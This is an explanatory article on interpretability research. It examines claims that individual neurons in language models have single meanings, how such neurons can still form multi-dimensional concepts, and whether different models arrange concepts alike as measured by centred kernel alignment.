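A *pole* is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron with one meaning when positive and another when negative can count as two clean poles. The GPT-2 XL sample comes from Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. With 500 neurons, sampling error is only about ±4 percentage points. Deciding what counts as one meaning adds more uncertainty, and Cammarata acknowledges that the Qwen figures depend on this and on how many weak activations are included. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the rise from 1.7 to 90 percent is not a like-for-like comparison.

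Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he considers the definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose, and several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. He also worries that a partial understanding of each neuron may not reveal what neurons do in combination.

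Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), relies less on judgements of meaning. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few selected groups of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the selected groups to zero raised prediction error by only 2.9 percent. Most neurons had either a single role or one that mattered far more than the others. Written descriptions predicted whether a neuron would respond to a passage with 95 percent accuracy, though the comparison was with random text, which is easy to tell apart from passages about a neuron's topic. When a neuron was removed, using its description to simulate its strong activations reversed 73 percent of the recoverable damage. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

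Work outside Goodfire suggests something similar. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that a model's calculations can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with sparse autoencoders. Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of sampled cases or fewer. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is John the Evangelist. Whether this neuron appears to represent one concept or two depends on whether one examines its single output or its two unrelated triggers.

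Even if each neuron has one job, a model may need many neurons for each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons per token 23 models had to keep to stay within the same 2.9 percent rise in error. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the number kept rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons also looked selective partly because the model had already sorted the tokens among its experts. The researchers had not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

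### Single-purpose neurons and many-dimensional concepts

Single-purpose neurons are compatible with rings and other shapes that need several dimensions. As Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, explain, a neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. An MLP block therefore adds

$$\sum_j n_jw_j$$

where $n_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ and $w_j$ is its output vector. Suppose seven neurons each respond to one weekday, and their output vectors are evenly spaced around a circle. Every neuron has one job, but together they produce a ring of rank two. If each neuron instead responded to a range of values that overlapped with its neighbours' ranges, the outputs could trace a continuous curve. The middle-layer neurons in video models that prefer different directions of motion could work this way.

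Even if every neuron had a single purpose, the residual stream could still hold concepts in superposition. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons across its layers, but its residual stream has only 1,600 dimensions, so the neurons' output vectors cannot all be perpendicular. If even 1 percent of the neurons each had a different purpose, there would be 3,072 purposes but at most 1,600 perpendicular directions. Cammarata's argument challenges the idea that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron, but it doesn't settle how much concepts interfere in the residual stream, where layers exchange information.

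There would be a conflict only if we assumed that a single neuron represents the whole concept. In the weekday example, we can learn from the Tuesday neuron what Tuesday adds to the residual stream, but not that Monday and Wednesday lie on either side of it. That information is in the angles between several neurons' output vectors.

### Do different models arrange concepts alike?

Models have different neurons and even different numbers of coordinates, but the distances and angles between concepts may still agree across models. Hu and colleagues tested this in 23 language models from six families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They compared the displacements described earlier, the clouds formed by 40 concepts in 100 Wikipedia passages each, and the arrangement of about 300 words in fixed prompts.

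Their main measure was *centred kernel alignment* (CKA). For each model, it uses a table of dot products between every pair of activations. If $K$ and $L$ are the tables for two models,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L)=\frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)}}$$

where HSIC measures how closely the entries of two tables rise and fall together after centring. Rotating or uniformly rescaling either activation space has no effect on the result. Because small samples inflate the usual calculation, Hu and colleagues used a corrected version. They also shuffled the matching between the models' items 200 times and counted only similarity above a threshold set by the shuffled scores.

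Concepts had similar arrangements in different models at the same relative depth. How often words occur together did not fully explain the similarity, which collapsed when the researchers scrambled the contexts. Word statistics alone can arrange the months in a ring, but these controls suggest that the models also share some structure that depends on the sentence.

The researchers also used one model to predict how context would move words in another. They set aside a fifth of roughly 1,000 words and predicted each one's movement in the target model as a weighted average of the remaining words' movements in that model. The weights came from similarities between movements in the source model. The predictions were significantly better than the baseline, and distorting the relationships between words made them worse.

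Models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, aligned more closely with the largest model, Qwen2.5-32B (correlation 0.78). The correlation between alignment and model size was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. Better models may therefore converge on similar arrangements, but Hu and colleagues could not separate the effect of ability from that of training data quality. Six of the 23 models also belong to the same family as Qwen2.5-32B.

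A second measure compared the main subspaces of the movements, and it also tracked MMLU scores. The size of each subspace came from a nearest-neighbour estimate of intrinsic dimension, which can be smaller than the number of directions the movements span, so the measure can leave out some of those directions. CKA includes all directions, but those with high variance contribute most to the dot products. Two models could therefore arrange a concept differently along low-variance directions and still get a high CKA score.
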